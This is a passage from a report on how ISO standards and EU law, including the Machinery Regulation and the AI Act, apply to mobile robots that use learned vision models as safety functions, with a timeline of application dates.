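A delivery robot on a public pavement doesn't fit neatly under either the industrial-truck standard or the service-robot standard. It isn't an industrial truck, and an earlier draft of the service-robot revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic. The robot in the Tallinn accident was on a pedestrian crossing.

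Legged robots don't have a finished standard of their own. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO had neither published nor begun one for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO has since written a committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't apply to a robot dog in a shopping centre.

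These standards focus on how reliable a safety function must be. A learned vision model could in principle provide that function, but its manufacturer would again face the problem of proving that it reaches the required level.

### European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems when they are built into a machine. The law therefore permits learned safety functions, but manufacturers can't approve them alone.

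It is less clear whether this covers a model that no longer learns once the robot is in use. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) interprets "self-evolving" as including models that manufacturers train and then freeze, but its interpretation doesn't bind courts or authorities. Most VLMs on robots are frozen, so if the interpretation is wrong, some manufacturers may be able to avoid the compulsory outside assessment.

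The regulation also adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines. CEN, the European standards body, lists additions on how these machines travel and on failures of their control circuits. A supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely, according to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment.

The EU's AI Act has its own rules for high-risk AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body for occupational safety standards, describes the move as a late proposal that long remained contentious. These are the dates as of December 2026:

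| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, though older documents give the uncorrected date of 14 January. The European Commission has yet to adopt the detailed AI requirements for machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, lists vision systems that detect humans among the devices affected. It adds that the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full even without harmonised standards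 on AI.

The July 2026 law also clarifies when an AI system is a safety component, which affects the three roles differently. A monitor meant to prevent injuries clearly is one. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency isn't, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an adviser on manners isn't a safety component, because a scanner would stop the robot even if the adviser failed. The same model on a robot without a scanner would probably be a safety component, even if the manufacturer called it an adviser.
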